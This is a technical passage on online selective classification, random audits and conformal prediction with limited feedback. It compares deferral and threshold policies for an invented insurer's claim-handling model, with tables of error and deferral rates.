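A system can randomly defer some cases it would otherwise have decided, as an alternative to auditing accepted answers. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) analyzes how well this can work when the system learns the truth only for cases it defers.

Their system chooses from a fixed list of rules, each of which assigns "pay", "refuse" or "defer" to every claim. If the remaining rules all agree on a claim, the system follows them. If they disagree, it defers with probability *p* and otherwise gives one of their answers. Whenever a deferral shows that a rule would have given a wrong answer, the system drops that rule for good. The benchmark is the rule that, in hindsight, makes no mistakes and defers least.

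A faulty rule makes about 1/*p* mistakes before a random deferral exposes it. At 1%, that is about 100 mistakes. Over *T* cases, the random deferrals themselves number at most about *pT*. If *p* is *T* to the power −*μ*, mistakes therefore grow like *T*^*μ* and extra deferrals like *T*^(1−*μ*). For 10,000 cases, leaving out constants, the trade-off looks like this:

| *μ* | Random deferral rate | Mistakes | Extra deferrals |
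|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10% | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 100 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 |

Gangrade and colleagues also proved that no method can do better in this respect, since the product of mistakes and extra deferrals must grow at least in proportion to *T*.

The left-out constants are large. With ten rules, a 1% random deferral rate and 95% certainty, the proved limit is about 54,000 mistakes, so it guarantees nothing about a run of 10,000 cases. The results were more encouraging in experiments with 600 rules on CIFAR-10 photographs and on readings from gas sensors, where the "expert" was a model with access to twice as many sensors. None of the rules was free of mistakes, so the system dropped a rule only when its observed error rate was too high. It still came close to the best combinations of mistakes and deferrals that any rule achieved in hindsight.

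When no rule is perfect, more random checks are needed in theory, because one mistake is no longer enough to reject a rule and the system has to estimate error rates. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies this harder problem. Its system either answers or requests the true answer, and it gets no feedback on the answers it gives. It makes random requests on a share *T*^(−1/3) of *T* cases, which is 464 in 10,000, compared with 100 at the middle setting above.

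Here the system answers with a *prediction set*, a list of plausible labels that should contain the right one at a chosen rate. Methods that build such lists are called *conformal prediction*. The system can choose how far below the top label's probability another label may fall and still be included. From each random query, it learns how every possible setting would have done on that case, and it shifts towards settings that would have included the right label in a short list.

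In one test, the classifier sorted language-model prompts into 14 safety categories, with 79% accuracy on ordinary prompts and 59% on prompts rewritten to evade it. The system queried about 5% of the labels and produced lists only somewhat longer than those from a method that saw every label. But its formal guarantee is weak at this scale, because with 32 possible settings and 10,000 cases, the guaranteed rate is 22 points below the target.

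Gangrade and colleagues suspect that choosing which cases to check by their content would work better in practice than checking at random. Skalse and colleagues proved that doing so can't improve their worst-case guarantees. An insurer can reasonably audit suspicious types of claim more often, as long as every accepted claim still has some chance of review.

### Methods that adjust the threshold as cases arrive

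Several recent methods move the threshold continually to keep an error rate near a target, but they don't all use the same error rate. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) distinguishes the total risk over all cases from the risk per accepted case. Other methods limit the share of the model's mistakes that escape review. The water-damage example gives very different figures for the three:

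| Wrong accepted answers as a share of | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| all claims | 2.5% | 6% |
| accepted claims | 5% | 10% |
| all the model's mistakes | 18% | 43% |

*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) limits the error over a whole fixed dataset. It uses a small number of expert labels to set an uncertainty threshold, then sends every case above that threshold to an expert. According to *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025), this keeps the overall error within the target with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Because the expert's labels count as correct, the error among the accepted answers can still exceed the target. If the model accepted only a fifth of the cases, a 5% target would allow a quarter of the accepted answers to be wrong.

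The closest match to the insurer's situation is Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*. People review every case below the threshold and spot-check each case above it with a fixed probability *γ*. The truth comes out only when somebody reviews a case. The target *α* is the share of the model's mistakes that may escape review. Only mistakes move the threshold, by an amount that depends on a step size *η*:

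- A mistake below the threshold lowers it by *ηα*.
- A mistake found in a spot check raises it by *η*(1 − *γ* − *α*)/*γ*.

With a target of 10%, spot checks on 5% of accepted cases and a step size of 0.01, the first kind of mistake lowers the threshold by 0.1 points and the second raises it by 17 points, for example from 80% to 97%. The increase is so large because each mistake found in a spot check represents about 20 mistakes above the threshold.

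The guarantee requires no assumptions about the model, its confidence scores or the cases, all of which may change in response to earlier reviews. It therefore holds through any number of retraining rounds, even if each one inflates the model's confidence. It does assume that reviewers catch every mistake they see. It also takes a long time to become precise. The expected share of escaped mistakes is within

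(1/*η* + 1/*γ*) / (expected number of mistakes)

of the target, so at these settings the model has to make 12,000 mistakes before the gap is sure to be below 1 point. The invented insurer's model makes 140 a month and would take seven years.

Under this target, a better model also does little to reduce the insurer's review work. If mistakes fell from 140 to 20 a month, the insurer could miss only two instead of 14, so adjusters would still have to review many claims to find the other 18. Gibbs and colleagues offer an alternative measure for when mistakes are rare.

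*Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (Zhang, Huang and Jin, 2026) applies random audits to pathology, where a model labels the types of cells in tissue images. The cells change as the pathologist moves across a slide, so a threshold set at the start soon stops being reliable. For each cell in a batch, the model makes a prediction set, which is a list of possible types. If the list contains only one type, the system accepts it. Otherwise, a pathologist chooses from the list later. The pathologist also labels a random 10% of each batch before the next one arrives, and these audits show whether the lists should be longer or shorter.

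The cumulative error stayed below the 10% target in tests on pancreas, lung and ovary tissue, while up to 70% of cells went without expert review. The target is a share of all cells, so if 70% are accepted without review, about 14% of the accepted labels could be wrong. A variant of the method gives a separate guarantee for each true cell type, which protects rare types, whose errors an overall average would hide.

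When a system learns the right answer after every decision, it needs no special audits, but it can still adjust its threshold wrongly. *Online selective conformal inference* (Humbert, Gazin and colleagues, 2025) shows why. With two possible answers, a prediction set that contains both can't be wrong, so every miss falls on the cases with a single answer, which are the accepted ones. If the system holds misses to 10% of all cases and accepts half the cases, 20% of the accepted answers are wrong. Humbert and colleagues correct this by adjusting the threshold only on accepted cases. A company that predicts equipment failures could do the same, since it eventually learns whether each machine failed.

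*The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2025) studies a hospital that can learn whether a patient is infected only by testing them. Its method tests the patients whose predicted risk is least clear and, with high probability, keeps the overall error rate below a limit at all times. It uses more tests than it would if the hospital knew the true risks in advance, but the number of extra tests grows only like the square root of the number of patients.

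The method can do this without random checks on confident predictions because it assumes that one logistic curve describes every patient's risk. Tests on doubtful patients then also reveal the risk of clear-cut ones. That kind of assumption would fail for the insurer's theft claims.

Chatbots usually have the opposite problem to a deferring system, since users rate only the answers they receive. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) uses such ratings to control the error rate among accepted answers. If a user marks an answer with a score of 0.92 as wrong, every threshold up to 0.92 would have let that mistake through, so one rating gives information about many thresholds. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) covers the case where the system receives the true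 label only if it was in the prediction set. *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues, 2026) assumes even less feedback. The system finds out only whether the set it chose contained a success, as when a ride-sharing company contacts several drivers and finds out whether the passenger got a ride. An insurer could use methods like these only if its customers also reported claims that it had wrongly paid.

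### Three ways to run the threshold

An insurer can leave its threshold at 90%, reset it using audited claims after each retraining round, or always defer the same share of claims. The third policy needs no labels, because the insurer only has to rank recent claims by confidence and set the threshold so that the chosen share falls below it.

The table compares the three policies in the invented model whose confidence starts out calibrated and spread evenly between 50% and 100%. The second policy targets a 5% accepted error rate and has enough audits to measure it exactly. The model's chances of being right range from 60% to 100% in the case of real improvement and from 50% to 90% in the case of harder claims. Each cell gives the deferral rate, followed by the accepted error rate.

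| Situation | Fixed 90% threshold | Reset on audits | Fixed 80% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80%, 5% | 80%, 5% | 80%, 5% |
| Five rounds of inflated confidence | 34.5%, 16.4% | 80%, 5% | 80%, 5% |
| Real improvement | 75%, 5% | 75%, 5% | 80%, 4% |
| Harder claims | 100%, none accepted | 100%, none accepted | 80%, 14% |

When there are only two possible answers, changes in temperature don't affect which cases are deferred under a fixed-share rule, because they never alter the ranking. Deferring a fixed share also keeps human labels coming in at a steady rate. But the insurer saves no work when the model really improves, and it accepts too many of the model's answers when claims become harder.

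A fixed share also gives no protection when retraining damages the confidence ranking. In the language-model experiment with five rounds of self-training, the error rate among the most confident fifth of answers rose from 13.3% to 20%. If pseudo-labels raise the model's confidence on theft claims but not on hail claims that started with the same confidence, the theft claims move up the ranking and stay accepted.

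Between audits, the insurer could use either the old threshold or the old share, whichever defers more claims. In the table, this would defer 80% of claims when confidence was inflated and all of them when claims became harder. After a real improvement, it would still defer 80% until audits showed that 75% was enough.

A low average error rate can hide a much higher one among cases just above the threshold, so the insurer should audit those cases more heavily. Distinguishing a 15% error rate from a 10% one among them takes about 250 audits.

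The adjuster has already decided every claim just below the threshold, so the insurer can use those decisions to judge whether it is safe to lower the threshold. But the insurer needs audits to find out whether it should raise the threshold.
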